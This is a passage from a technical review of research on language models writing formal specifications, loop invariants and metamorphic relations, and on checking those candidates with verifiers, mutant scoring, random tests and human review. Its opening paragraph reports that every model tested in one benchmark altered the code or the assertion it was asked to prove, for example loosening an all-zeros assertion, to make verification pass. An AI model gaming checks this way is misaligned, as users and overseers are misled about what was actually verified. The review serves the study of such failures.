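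A model can also raise its score by altering the code or the assertion it was given to verify. *LiveFMBench* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models with publicly downloadable weights on 630 C programs, each with an assertion to prove. The models had to add the preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants that the proof needed. This task differs from translating prose because the assertion already states the goal formally. In one case, a model rewrote an assertion that every element of an array was zero so that some elements could be 1. Every model altered at least one program, and scores fell by about a fifth when Xu and colleagues disqualified answers that changed the code or the assertion.

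The lowest figures come from TLA+, a language that engineers at Amazon and Microsoft use to describe distributed systems. In *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?*, Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) asked models to recreate 26 published specifications from their comments. With the best prompt for each measure, 26.6% of the attempts by 25 open-weight models were valid TLA+, and 8.6% passed a model checker, a program that explores every state a small version of the system can reach. These are averages over models, some of them tiny. The 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 passed the model checker on 14 of the 26 specifications, the most of any open-weight model. GPT-5 wrote valid TLA+ every time but passed the model checker on only 7.

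Those numbers can understate or overstate the models' ability. With three of the four prompts, no open-weight model produced a specification that passed the model checker, but Bisharat and colleagues attribute at least 97% of these failures to the test set-up, such as modules the checker could not find. GPT-5 received one of these three prompts, so its score may be too low for the same reason. Scores may also be too high, because a specification of a system other than the one in the comments can pass if it satisfies the properties the checker was configured to test.

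### Why the scores differ so much

The table sets out a headline result from each study with the conditions that produced it.

| Study | Model | Starting material | Feedback | Success means | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faria and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 with GPT-5.2 | Code, comments and tests | Verifier | Dafny proves the code and the tests | 98% |
| Ye and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Description | Tests it generated | Specification passes hidden tests | 87% |
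| Lee and Heo | GPT-4.1 mini | Description and three examples | Logic solver | Accepts right outputs, rejects most wrong ones | 63% on exercises, 46% on harder problems |
| Xu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Code and an assertion | Verifier | The assertion is proved | 79% on older programs, 58% on newer ones, after five rounds |
| Bisharat and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 8B | Comments | None | Model checker finds no error | 54% (GPT-5: 27%) |
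| Yang and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Description and code | None on the specification | A proof for every right output, none for a wrong one | 28% |

Feedback explains much of the range in success rates. Faria and colleagues gave their two models 110 small Dafny programs with the formal annotations removed, and returned the verifier's error messages after each failure. The models solved 47% at the first attempt, 95% within five attempts and 98% within eight. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved similarly in Xu and colleagues' tests, from 30% to 61% on older programs and from 5% to 23% on programs collected in 2025. Five rounds of revision brought it to 79% on the older programs and 58% on the newer ones. The newer programs were also longer and more complex, so the lower scores on them do not prove that models had memorised the older ones.

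*Beyond Basic Specifications?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using a verifier's feedback on C programs. One deletes the conditions that the verifier rejects, as Houdini does, and the other has the model rewrite them. Deletion was more efficient, while rewriting corrected more errors and kept more expressive conditions. In some tests, the models could also write axioms, which the verifier assumes without proof. A false axiom can invalidate the whole verification, so a person should read every one.

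Feedback from a verifier pushes a model to match the code, even where the code differs from the description. Faria and colleagues compared the generated preconditions and postconditions with expert versions and found 106 of the 110 logically equivalent. In the other four, the model had followed the code instead of the description. One was the strong postcondition for searching a list. The other three omitted a restriction on the inputs, such as that a list must not be empty, because the code worked without it. The researchers exposed all four by adding tests that cannot be proved from a correct specification, and Claude then corrected them. The programs in this study were correct, but if a program were faulty, the model could copy its mistake into the specification, as happens in mining.

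The age of the model matters too. On the same Dafny programs and with the same feedback, GPT-4 from 2023 solved 35% in ten attempts, and Claude Opus 4.5 alone solved 96%. The most recent models in any of these studies date from December 2025 and are a year behind the best current models. Current models would probably score higher, particularly where the obstacle was invalid syntax or a difficult proof. A better model does not remove the ambiguity in a request, although it may detect it more reliably.

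Models score lower in less common languages because they have seen fewer examples of them. The public collection of TLA+ specifications has a few hundred modules, and models repeatedly inserted semicolons and mathematical symbols that TLA+ does not allow. Only 1% of Claude Opus 4.5's attempts in Dafny had syntax errors, whereas 40% of its specifications in Rocq were invalid. A machine rejects mistakes of this kind before a reviewer sees them. The errors that reach a reviewer are valid conditions with the wrong meaning, and none of the headline percentages measures those errors separately.

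### How much writing it saves

Faria and colleagues also measured whether such a tool saves people work. They gave six tasks each to seven master's students with six weeks' experience of Dafny. Each task was to add the missing preconditions, postconditions, loop invariants and proof hints to a short program, such as one that finds the smallest element of an array. Students had up to 15 minutes per task, and did three tasks by hand and three with an assistant that drafts the annotations. They were split into two groups, and one group did by hand the tasks that the other did with the assistant.

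The students succeeded in 85.7% of tasks with the assistant, taking 6.2 minutes on average, and in 42.1% by hand, taking 11.1 minutes. An even split of the 42 tasks would give 21 by hand, but 42.1% corresponds to 8 out of 19, so two manual attempts were probably left out. The difference is large for so few people, but they were beginners, and an experienced Dafny programmer would have less to gain.

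The tasks also came with tests that would pass only if the specification was right, so a student could accept whatever the assistant produced once Dafny reported success, without judging whether the conditions matched the intended behaviour. The assistant saved students time on writing the conditions. Someone specifying a problem without known answers would have no such tests, and would have to spend some of that time reading the conditions and deciding whether they are true.

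## Can language models propose useful metamorphic relations?

Testers can use a metamorphic relation to check a program without knowing the right answers. The relation consists of a rule for turning one input (the source) into another (the follow-up) and a relation that should hold between the two outputs. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni write this as the implication *R*ᵢ(*x*₁, *x*₂) ⇒ *R*ₒ(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂)) in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025). If the inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ satisfy *R*ᵢ, the outputs of the program *f* must satisfy *R*ₒ.

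One candidate relation is that closing a road should never make a route planner return a shorter route. Suppose two roads join two towns. The road through the centre is 9 km long and takes 20 minutes, and the bypass is 12 km long and takes 10 minutes. The source input is the map with both roads open, and the follow-up is the same map with the bypass closed.

| Planner | Both roads open | Bypass closed | Relation |
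|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly finds the shortest route | 9 km | 9 km | holds |
| Should find the shortest route but prefers the bypass | 12 km | 9 km | violated |
| Correctly finds the quickest route | 12 km | 9 km | violated |

The relation exposes the second planner's bug only if the tester closes the right road. If the tester closed the central road instead, this planner would return 12 km both times and pass.

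The third planner gives the same outputs as the second, but for this planner both outputs are correct. The relation is false here because it tacitly assumes that the planner minimises distance. It should instead compare whatever the planner minimises. The third planner minimises time, and its route goes from 10 minutes to 20, which satisfies the amended relation. The amended relation can be proved, because every route open after the closure was also open before it, so the best route afterwards cannot be better than the best one before. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) calls optimisation a rare domain with an endless supply of provably valid relations. In other domains, people guess, mine or crowdsource relations and cannot be sure that they hold.

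As a precaution, the method in *Assessing Behavioral Validation in UI Component Test Suites Using Inferred Metamorphic Relations* (2026) requires the model to state when each relation applies and to cite supporting evidence from the component's documentation or code. The method then discards relations that rest on undocumented behaviour. A reviewer can check the stated conditions and evidence, but the model may still miss some conditions.

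People also overlook conditions. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave its models a hand-written example of a relation for XML, a common format for structured data. Under this relation, adding an attribute to an element should raise its attribute count by one. But XML allows each attribute name only once per element, so the count stays the same if the element already has an attribute of that name.

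### From a requirements document to a running check

Shin, Pastore and colleagues used ChatGPT to derive metamorphic relations from technical documents (*Towards Generating Executable Metamorphic Relations Using Large Language Models*, 2024). A single prompt for the whole task produced nothing meaningful, so they divided it into the steps an engineer would take. Their first prompts explained the task and supplied the document. They then asked ChatGPT to find the sentences about the software's inputs and outputs, and finally to rewrite those sentences as relations.

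A second series of prompts has the model translate the relations into code. These prompts describe a small language for executable relations, show three worked conversions, list the functions the software offers, and then request the translation.

The paper's example is an online shop whose requirements say that customers can filter a search by price, brand and so on. ChatGPT proposed a plausible relation: adding a filter should reduce the number of results or make them match the filter more closely. The code passes a search if the list gets shorter or if a function for "more relevant results" returns true. ChatGPT invented that function, and someone would still have to decide what it should do. A filter that wrongly hid half the matching items would also satisfy the relation.

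Siemens then tried the method on four of its simulation applications, for ships, wind turbines, aircraft engines and aerodynamic noise. Its requirements were confidential, so it supplied 83 pages of public technical documents instead. GPT-4 derived 50 relations from them. Three practitioners rated the relations, and two of them rated the same 14, so there were 64 ratings for each statement.

| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
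|---|---|---|---|
| The relation is easy to understand | 49 | 12 | 3 |
| It captures a property that testing should consider | 41 | 10 | 13 |
| It helps identify the expected outputs | 18 | 19 | 27 |

The practitioner who gave 12 of the 27 disagreements in the last row said that most of the relations were correct and useful as reminders of what to test, but too generic to derive a test from. A colleague thought the documents might be the cause. None of the rated statements was directly about whether the relation was true, so the ratings are weak evidence about soundness.

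Shin and colleagues also checked how well GPT-3.5, an older model, translated ten published security relations for a web application into code. One of the researchers judged 107 of the 136 lines correct. Many of the errors were misused functions or notation, but some lines tested the wrong thing. One checked that the application had returned an error page when it should have checked that it had not. A person who had approved the relation in plain English would not have seen this error. Newer models would make fewer such mistakes, but someone still has to check that the code matches the approved sentence.

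### How many of the relations are true

Qian and colleagues used three more recent models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, to propose 3,475 relations for ten open-source software libraries. Two of the researchers, both experienced in metamorphic testing, kept only the relations they agreed were applicable. They kept 77.3%, so without this review more than a fifth of the accepted relations would have been unsuitable.

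Models do better with a more specific task. *MR-Coupler* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that first looks for parts of a program that belong together, such as a function that encrypts a text and one that decrypts it. It then asks a model how the two are related. For this pair, decrypting an encrypted text should give back the original. Each function in the study had about 30 candidate partners, which the tool narrowed to about seven. With the best of four models, the tool's tests exposed 22 of 50 real bugs. Without this help, the same model's relations exposed only seven.

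Two experienced testers checked 100 of the tool's tests by hand. They found 89 correct and eight incorrect, mostly because the test code was faulty or the relation failed on unusual inputs. The tests had already passed an automatic filter, so the model's first proposals were probably worse. "Correct" meant that the relation was present in the code, which may not be what the programmer intended. The testers could not judge the other three tests because the software was too specialised. The share they could not judge would presumably be much larger for constraints on an unsolved scientific problem than for ordinary Java code.

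Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) review 93 studies in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* and find similarly mixed results. In an early trial of ChatGPT on nine systems, many of the proposed relations were vague, unjustifiable or wrong. A later project, on a program used in thermal-hydraulic safety design, combined structured prompts, the model's checks of its own output and expert feedback. It produced all 44 relations that experts had identified, plus 24 new ones. That result is encouraging for proposing relations, but it depended on experts who knew the subject well enough to correct the model.

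Models still propose relations that sound plausible but are invalid, incomplete or ambiguous. Zheng and colleagues warn that as writing relations gets easier, validating them may become the bottleneck. A relation that holds for one type of output can be false for another. In the survey's introductory example, replacing "good" with "excellent" in a film review should not change a program's verdict of positive, neutral or negative. If the program gives a numerical score instead, the score may rightly rise, as Cho and colleagues note of a change from "great" to "superb".

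### Letting a model grade the relations

If validation is the bottleneck, one shortcut is to have a model vet the relations. Zhang, Towey and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Human Expertise*, asked GPT-4 for eight relations for each of nine systems, ranging from a sine function to automatic parking. Software testing experts then scored the relations, as did a version of GPT-4 configured with the same marking scheme.

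Each relation could earn up to three points for correctness. The GPT evaluator gave all 72 relations full marks. The experts' average scores ranged from 1.6 for weather forecasting and traffic lights to 2.7 for finding the shortest path.

Some of the experts' objections were about missing conditions. According to one relation for regression, which fits a formula to data, adding a constant to the input data changes only the formula's constant term. The experts pointed out that this can fail when the formula contains interactions between inputs. Suppose the true formula is *y* = *x*₁*x*₂, and we add 1 to every value of *x*₁. In terms of the new values, the formula is *y* = *x*₁*x*₂ − *x*₂, so the coefficient of *x*₂ changes from 0 to −1.

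For automatic parking, GPT-4 proposed that changing the vehicle's size should lead to an appropriate adjustment in strategy. The experts objected that the relation did not define "appropriate", and that some parking systems may not be designed to take size into account.

The experts gave some true relations low marks. All eight relations for adding up a list of numbers are true, but they averaged only 2.0 because the experts thought most of them merely restated what a sum is. The shortest-path relations averaged 2.7 even though one of them is false. Under the false relation, shortening a road that is not on the shortest route leaves that route unchanged. But in the earlier example, cutting the bypass from 12 km to 8 km would make it the shortest route.

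Under the marking scheme, any relation that contradicts what the system is supposed to do scores zero for correctness. If all the experts had given this one a zero, the average for the eight could not have exceeded 2.625, so at least one expert must have scored it higher. The GPT evaluator missed the error, and at least some of the experts seem to have missed it too.

The GPT evaluator would have removed none of the relations if it had been used to filter them for correctness. It was built on the same model that had proposed them, so it may have shared that model's blind spots. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model could first screen relations for criteria such as novelty and feasibility, and people could then check correctness. They also expect a model to be more useful when the experts do not know the system, but they did not test this case, which matters most for answers nobody can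 check. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a current model would probably catch the shortest-path error. It is harder to say whether it would catch a missing condition that no expert knew about either.

### When a relation raises a false alarm

Cho and colleagues measured how often violations of metamorphic relations are real faults. They collected 191 relations from 44 research papers, rather than asking a model to propose them, and ran 36 on three language models in tasks such as answering questions and judging sentiment. About 18% of some 561,000 tests violated the relation. Three of the researchers divided 967 violations among themselves and judged 62% to be real faults. They had sampled equally from every combination of model, task and relation, so 62% is not the share of real faults among all violations.

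They attributed only one of the 967 violations to a nonsensical relation. The most common cause of false alarms was the step that altered the input. For example, one relation holds that a misspelt word should not change the answer, but the program that introduced the misspellings turned "capital of Chile" into "apitpul of Chile". In other cases, the program that compared the outputs caused the false alarm. It treated two ways of saying that the answer is unknown as different answers, and "son" and "successor" as conflicting descriptions of how Charles II was related to Charles I.

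A person could therefore vet every relation correctly and still face many false alarms. Relations proposed by a model would probably cause more, because some of them would be false. Someone has to read two inputs and two outputs to check each alarm. Rerunning the test does little to separate real faults from false alarms, since 21% of the real faults and 23% of the false alarms recurred in all ten runs.

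Many faults also went undetected. The researchers used labelled data to check whether the model's first answer was right, and in nearly three-quarters of the tests where it was wrong, the relation still held.

The researchers could sort the alarms because they understood the questions and could judge the answers. When nobody can do that, a false relation may lead people to break a system that works. In the route example, someone who trusted the original relation would see the quickest-route planner violate it whenever closing a fast road sent drivers down a shorter, slower one. In trying to fix the planner, they might make it choose the slow road from the start.

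## How can a machine test a candidate before a person sees it?

Reviewers have limited time and sometimes accept false candidates, so researchers want programs to discard the bad ones first. A verifier can test a specification of existing code by trying to prove that the code meets it, but a specification that requires almost nothing can also pass. In the Java Modeling Language (JML), which programmers use to write preconditions and postconditions for Java, the postcondition `ensures true` holds whatever a program returns. A verifier will therefore always accept it, even though it can't catch a wrong answer.

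*VeriAct* (Misu, Ma and Lopes, 2026) gives a less obvious example. A Java method swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A language model wrote a postcondition requiring only that the method return an upper-case letter when given a lower-case one. The verifier accepted this postcondition, although it allows the method to return "Q" for "b" and any character for "B". The model's precondition, by contrast, was too strict, because it excluded digits, which the method handles correctly.

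### Scoring a specification on known answers

Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, scores a specification without needing a program that implements it. The method starts from a set *T* of tests, each pairing an input *i* with an output *o* that somebody knows to be right. A tool alters the right outputs to make a second set, *M*, which pairs the same inputs with mutants *o*′. With vertical bars for "the number of", the two measures of a specification *S* are:

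soundness = |{(*i*, *o*) in *T* that *S* accepts}| / |*T*|

completeness = |{(*i*, *o*′) in *M* that *S* rejects}| / |*M*|

The postcondition `ensures true` scores 1 for soundness and 0 for completeness, while a postcondition that no output can satisfy scores 0 for soundness and 1 for completeness. A specification therefore has to do well on both measures.

Lahiri's main example is a Dafny specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements common to two lists. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". It requires that every element of the result is in both lists and that no element occurs twice. In one of the tests, the lists are [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], and the right answer is [4, 5]. Lahiri's tool makes up to five mutants of each list by dropping an element or inserting a random one. The table shows a possible set of five.

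| Output | Right? | GPT-4's specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| [4, 5] | yes | accepts | accepts |
| [4] | no | accepts | rejects |
| [5] | no | accepts | rejects |
| [4, 5, 9] | no | rejects | rejects |
| [8, 4, 5] | no | rejects | rejects |
| [4, 4, 5] | no | rejects | rejects |

GPT-4's specification accepts the one correct output, so its soundness is 1/1 = 1. It rejects three of the five mutants, so its completeness is 3/5 = 0.6, the same score Lahiri's tool gave it. The correction only changes Dafny's `==>` ("if … then") in the first part to `<==>` ("if and only if"), so that a number is in the result exactly when it is in both lists. Soundness is still 1, and completeness rises to 5/5 = 1.

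The score of 0.6 makes the original specification look better than it is. GPT-4's specification rejects every insertion, because the new element is either missing from one of the lists or repeats one already in the result, but it accepts every deletion. Since [4, 5] has only two elements to delete, at least three of any five different mutants must be insertions, and the score cannot fall below 0.6. If all five had been insertions, the score would have been 1 and the test would not have shown that the specification accepts deletions. The tool also never tries the empty list, the simplest wrong answer that the specification accepts, because reaching it from [4, 5] takes two deletions.

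### Where the experts' labels were wrong

A computer cannot always evaluate a Dafny specification by running it, because the specification may refer to all integers at once. Lahiri's tool therefore uses the verifier. It replaces the method's body with lines that fix the input and output, and the verifier tries to prove that the postcondition holds for those values. If the proof fails for a mutant, the tool counts the mutant as rejected.

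Verifiers fail to prove some true statements, so a failed proof doesn't always mean that the specification rejects the mutant. To reduce the risk of misreading a failure, Lahiri computes completeness only for specifications that the verifier has already proved for all the right outputs. A mutant differs from a right output only in its values, so both proofs should take much the same reasoning. If the proof fails for the mutant, the specification probably rejects it.

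The specifications came from a published set of 153, and the tool could handle 64 of them. Its simple parser failed on many of the others, and some needed impractically long proofs. To confirm from the definition that 97 is prime, for example, the verifier has to consider every smaller number.

The researchers who built the set had labelled each specification wrong, weak or strong by hand. With a few exceptions, those labelled strong scored above 0.66 for completeness and those labelled weak scored below. Besides the specification for common elements, Lahiri found two more that were wrongly labelled strong. One was for the largest difference between any two numbers in a list. It required only that the result be at least as large as every difference, so for [2, 9] it would accept 1,000. The other, for removing the elements of one list from another, had the same one-way implication as the specification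 for common elements.

Three other specifications labelled strong failed the soundness check because the tests were wrong. The researchers had made mistakes when copying the tests from another language, and one test gave the cube of 5 as 25.

### Verified and meaningfully verified

Misu, Ma and Lopes, who had helped to build the set of specifications that Lahiri examined, published Spec-Harness in 2026. It adapts Lahiri's method to Java. It applies the two measures to postconditions and adds two for preconditions: the share of valid inputs that a precondition admits and the share of invalid inputs that it excludes. To get the right outputs, the researchers run the original Java methods, which they assume are correct.

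Misu and colleagues call a specification meaningfully verified if the verifier accepts it and its postcondition scores at least 0.5 for both soundness and completeness. They used this standard to compare the older mining tools with systems based on language models. One language-model system, SpecGen, has a model draft a specification and revise it using the verifier's error messages. The table gives the results on SpecGenBench, a set of 120 short Java methods.

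| Proposer | Verified | Meaningfully verified |
|---|---|---|
| Houdini | 86% | 2% |
| Daikon | 18% | 1% |
| SpecGen | 54% | 24% |

Houdini's first figure is high because Houdini deletes every candidate the verifier refutes. Most of what remains is too weak to reject a wrong output. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best result of any single model, at 50%, and all the models with public weights scored below 20%.

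A threshold of 0.5 is lenient, because a specification can reach it while rejecting half of the correct outputs and accepting half of the mutants. GPT-4's specification for common elements, with scores of 1 and 0.6, would count as meaningfully verified. The share of specifications that are safe to rely on is therefore probably well below 50%. A sound specification can also score too low if the verifier fails to prove that it accepts a correct output.

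Results were worse on FormalBench, a larger set of Java methods with more complicated loops and branches. No model had more than 11% of its specifications meaningfully verified there, and Houdini fell from 54% to 0%. *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (Le-Cong, Le and Murray, 2025), which introduced FormalBench, measures completeness differently. It makes small changes to the program rather than to its output, and counts how many of the changed programs no longer satisfy the specification.

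Le-Cong and colleagues checked this measure against human judgement by having people label 20 model-written specifications as complete or incomplete. The eight labelled complete scored higher on average (0.91) than the 12 labelled incomplete (0.77), but the scores of the incomplete ones varied so much that some must have overlapped with those of the complete ones. A reviewer who saw a score of 0.85 would be unsure which group the specification belonged to.

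The two ways of measuring completeness can give very different impressions of the same methods. Only 11% of the FormalBench specifications that GPT-4o wrote with its simplest prompt passed the verifier, but Le-Cong and colleagues gave these an average completeness of 80%. One likely reason is that their specifications include loop invariants. A change inside a loop can violate an invariant even when the program's output still satisfies the postcondition. Such a specification is good for detecting changes to this particular program, but may be of little use for checking an answer from another source when only the answer is available.

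### Returning the scores to the proposer

A machine can also use the scores to improve a candidate instead of discarding it. VeriAct, the second system in Misu and colleagues' paper, has a model draft a specification for a Java method and run the verifier on it. If the verifier reports errors, another tool classifies them and suggests repairs. Once the specification passes, Spec-Harness scores it. If the postcondition accepts too many mutants, the model tightens it and runs the checks again, for up to three rounds.

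With GPT-4o, VeriAct raised the share of meaningfully verified specifications by 5 percentage points on SpecGenBench and 12 on FormalBench, compared with the best prompts found by automatic search. In most successful runs, the first round fixed errors in notation and the second strengthened a specification that the verifier had already accepted. The tasks that still failed tended to need logical expressions that the model could not write correctly whatever feedback it received.

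The gains are measured by the same scores that guided the repairs, so they may overstate the improvement. A postcondition that listed the right output for each test input would score 1 for both soundness and completeness without specifying the output for any other input. When this kind of feedback is used, the final score therefore needs to come from a second set of tests that the proposer never has access to.

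### Random tests in place of proofs

A verifier can also test a specification against every wrong output at once. For a sorting program, it tries to prove from the specification alone that the result for [3, 1, 2] is [1, 2, 3]. If the specification requires only that the result be in ascending order and contain every element of the input, it also allows [1, 2, 3, 10], so the proof fails and reveals the gap. *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests* (Swamy and Lahiri, 2026) used this technique to find and repair gaps in specifications that AI agents had written for the algorithms in a standard textbook.

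The technique depends on cheap proofs. Feng (2026), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, reports that a budget for dozens of these tests in Dafny covers only three or four in Lean, where fewer proofs are automatic. Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, therefore replaced the proofs with random testing. For each test, their system tries to refute three statements:

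- the precondition admits the input
- the postcondition accepts the right output
- the postcondition rejects every other output.

The third statement covers infinitely many outputs, so testing cannot prove it, but a single counterexample refutes it. Feng and colleagues give the example of a program that should return "true" if a list is a rotation of a sorted list, such as [3, 4, 1, 2], and "false" otherwise. A draft postcondition required only that the list have this property when the result is "true". For [1, 2, 3] the correct result is "true", but the postcondition also accepts "false". A program that always returned "false" would therefore meet the specification.

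The draft also had a precondition that needlessly excluded single-element lists. The test on [1, 2, 3] could not reveal this because that list has three elements.

Random outputs rarely expose a flaw in a specification, because most are so wrong that even a weak specification rejects them. The system therefore makes small changes to the correct output, such as flipping "true" to "false", adding 1 to a number or inserting an element. In one published task, a program has to write a number in binary between two copies of "db", so 0 becomes "db0db". Changing one character gave "db/db", which the specification also accepted. The specification converted each character to a digit by subtracting the code for "0" from the character's code, and in Lean, subtracting a natural number from a smaller one gives 0. The code for "/" is one less than the code for "0", so the specification treated "/" as a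 zero.

That specification comes from *CLEVER*, a benchmark for verified programming in Lean that was meant to exclude specifications with vacuous solutions. *Verina* (2025) is a similar benchmark whose specifications were all manually inspected. Random testing still flagged 18 of the 104 CLEVER specifications that the researchers could convert to a suitable form and 13 of Verina's 188, or about 10% overall. Most of the flagged specifications were too weak. One from Verina, for finding the last position of a number in a sorted list, accepted −2 as an answer, the same gap that Claude Opus 4.5 left in its weak postcondition for searching a list. Both benchmark teams acknowledged the errors.

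For tasks with several right answers, the third statement is false even when the specification is perfect. The corrected specification for common elements accepts both [4, 5] and [5, 4], as it should if order does not matter. If the system tried [5, 4], it would wrongly flag the specification as too weak.

### Tests written by a model

Every method so far needs some outputs known to be correct. A person can supply them, but writing good tests takes time, so Feng and colleagues have the model draft about ten along with the specification. If the model misread the task, though, its tests may contain the same mistake, as VeriSpecGen's could.

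In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, Cunha and Macedo (2025) gave GPT-5 a requirement in plain English and asked it for tests before anyone had written a specification. The tests were in Alloy, a language for describing which arrangements of things a system allows. A positive test describes an arrangement that the specification should accept, and a negative test describes one that it should reject.

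One of the requirements was "Only students can be enrolled in courses". GPT-5's positive test had one student enrolled in one course, and its negative test had a professor, who was not a student, enrolled in two. A specification that instead requires every student to be enrolled in a course fails the negative test, because it accepts the professor's enrolment. But both tests miss the most common mistake among Cunha and Macedo's students, which is to specify that no professor is enrolled in a course. In this system a person can be both a professor and a student, and only a test with such a person would show the error.

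Given a prompt with several worked examples, GPT-5 wrote three positive and three negative tests for each of 43 requirements, and 96% of the tests were valid. Cunha and Macedo then ran tests on thousands of wrong specifications submitted by students. The table shows how many of these specifications passed every test, averaged over the requirements.

| Positive and negative tests per requirement | Wrong specifications that passed |
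|---|---|
| 1 of each | 38% |
| 2 of each | 17% |
| 3 of each | 10% |
| 4 of each | 7% |
| 5 of each | 6% |

These figures are more convincing than scores on artificial mutants because people really made these mistakes. But they are somewhat optimistic, since they cover only the requirements for which all of GPT-5's tests were valid (35 of the 43, with five tests of each kind). Cunha and Macedo could identify these requirements because they had a correct specification for each one, which someone who needs the tests would not have.

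Most of the invalid tests involved a few ambiguous requirements. Of the 14 tests that contradicted the correct specification, nine concerned the rule "A professor cannot teach colleagues". GPT-5 took "colleagues" to mean all other professors, but the intended meaning was professors who teach a course together. It made the same mistake in all three runs, so asking again and keeping the majority answer would not have helped. Many students had misread the rule the same way. In such a case, a model's tests would confirm a student's wrong specification.

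### Mistakes that the mutants leave out

How informative a completeness score is depends on the mutants used to compute it. Lahiri argues that they should resemble the mistakes that people and AI systems naturally make. Dropping an element or adding 1 to a number imitates many programming errors, but a model's typical mistake on a hard question may be quite different. For example, a route planner that goes wrong is more likely to return a complete, plausible route that is slightly too long than the right route with one town missing. A constraint requiring only that consecutive towns be connected would reject many routes with a town deleted but accept every plausible route that is too long.

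Weaker models might be a better source of wrong answers, because their mistakes are probably closer to those of the system under review. But someone would still have to know that those answers were wrong. A specification that rejects every realistic mistake in the tests can still have gaps, for instance because the tests leave out a whole type of input.

### When no right output is known

Without known answers, a machine cannot compute either score, but it can still use a solver to check for contradictory or vacuous specifications. Lee and Heo's system Expecto had only these checks when it worked without examples, and it got fewer specifications right.

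A machine can also look for two different outputs that the specification accepts for the same input. GPT-4's specification for common elements accepts both [4] and [5]. This reveals an error even if nobody knows the right answer, because the lists have different elements and the question has only one set of common elements. Feng suggests a general version for tasks with several right answers. A user defines when two answers are equivalent, and the machine searches for two accepted answers that aren't. If the rule is "the same elements in any order", the corrected specification passes, since [4, 5] and [5, 4] are equivalent. Feng's version is still a proposal, and on a hard problem the machine might have trouble finding even one output that the specification accepts. It would also miss a specification that accepts only a single, wrong answer.

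Researchers can also compare different authors' specifications for the same task. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, did this for all 161 tasks in CLEVER. AI agents wrote their own specification from each task's description, without any examples in the first round, and then tried to prove it equivalent to the published one. When they could not, they had to argue either that one of the two was wrong or that both were defensible readings of the description.

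The audit found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of the 161 tasks, many more than random testing had flagged, and the CLEVER team accepted every finding. In 48 of the 80, the error was a slip in the Lean notation, such as writing "*P* and *Q*" for "if *P* then *Q*". Another 21 errors came from misinterpreting the description. Agents running Claude Opus 4.6 produced the list of errors. Sosso and colleagues checked it against the verdicts of GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, which between them flagged 77 of the 81 faulty tasks (one task had a faulty definition instead of a faulty specification) and eight of the 80 sound ones.

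Comparison also exposed far more errors than verification did. For 34 of the 81 faulty tasks, the Claude agents succeeded in writing a program and proving that it met the published specification. They did so particularly often when the error had made the specification too weak.

Specifications can disagree without anyone having made a mistake. In 13 tasks, the published specification was sound, but the agents' versions never matched it because the agents read the description differently. Most of these differences concerned which inputs the program should handle. These are good questions to ask a person, and Lahiri also recommends consulting users where candidates disagree.

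Agreement between two specifications is weaker evidence, because both can be wrong. In one task, GPT-5.4's specification contained the same error as the published one, so the agent proved the two equivalent. The error came to light only in a later run, when the agent had test cases with known answers. In another task, Claude proved two specifications equivalent, but no program could satisfy either.

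The audit is the best evidence that machines can find errors in specifications without depending on known outputs, but its conditions were favourable. The tasks were short programming exercises that the agents could mostly solve, and the agents could consult the benchmark's test cases when deciding which specification was wrong. If a question is too hard for every available model, independent specifications might disagree for many reasons, and the models might not be able to tell which is right.

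A machine can find some of the missing answers by solving easier versions of the question. A program can find the shortest route between five towns by trying every possibility, so a machine can test a candidate constraint on thousands of small maps before applying it to a large one. This would eliminate many false candidates, but not one that holds on every small map and fails on some large ones. To reject that candidate, a reviewer would have to understand why the constraint should hold.

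## How accurately do people judge candidates, and do examples help?

Machines can refute many false candidates, but people have to recognise the rest. In experiments where the researchers already knew which candidates were false, people accepted between a quarter and well over half of them. Researchers who mined invariants from programs had at first thought false candidates would be easy to spot. People do better when a checker flags conflicts with the code, and sometimes when they judge concrete cases instead of formulas.

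### Judging Daikon's invariants on paper

In the most detailed of these experiments, *Understanding User Understanding* (2012), Staats, Hong and colleagues asked 30 students to judge invariants that Daikon had mined from three small Java classes: a stack, a matrix and a polynomial function. Eleven were graduate students at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) and 19 were undergraduates at Kyungpook National University (KNU). Each student received between 84 and 127 candidates from one class.

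To find out which candidates were true, the researchers tried to refute them with 100,000 random tests and 24 hours of testing with a second program. Three researchers then examined by hand the candidates that no test had refuted.

The task was easier than real vetting because the students could assume that the program was correct. A candidate was true if it matched what the code did, so nobody had to work out what the programmer had intended. The students also spent at least 20 minutes studying the class and writing five invariants of their own before they saw Daikon's. But they worked from paper printouts and could not run anything. The KNU students had 35 minutes to judge the candidates, or about 25 seconds per candidate for the stack.

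The table shows the average results. The last column gives the share of accepted constraints that would be false, calculated by applying each group's average rates to its set of candidates.

| Class and university | Candidates | False before vetting | True ones accepted | False ones rejected | False after vetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack, KAIST | 85 | 35% | 90.9% | 55.5% | 21% |
| Stack, KNU | 85 | 35% | 74.5% | 41.4% | 30% |
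| Matrix, KAIST | 127 | 18% | 75.9% | 73.9% | 7% |
| Matrix, KNU | 88 | 20% | 69.0% | 60.1% | 13% |
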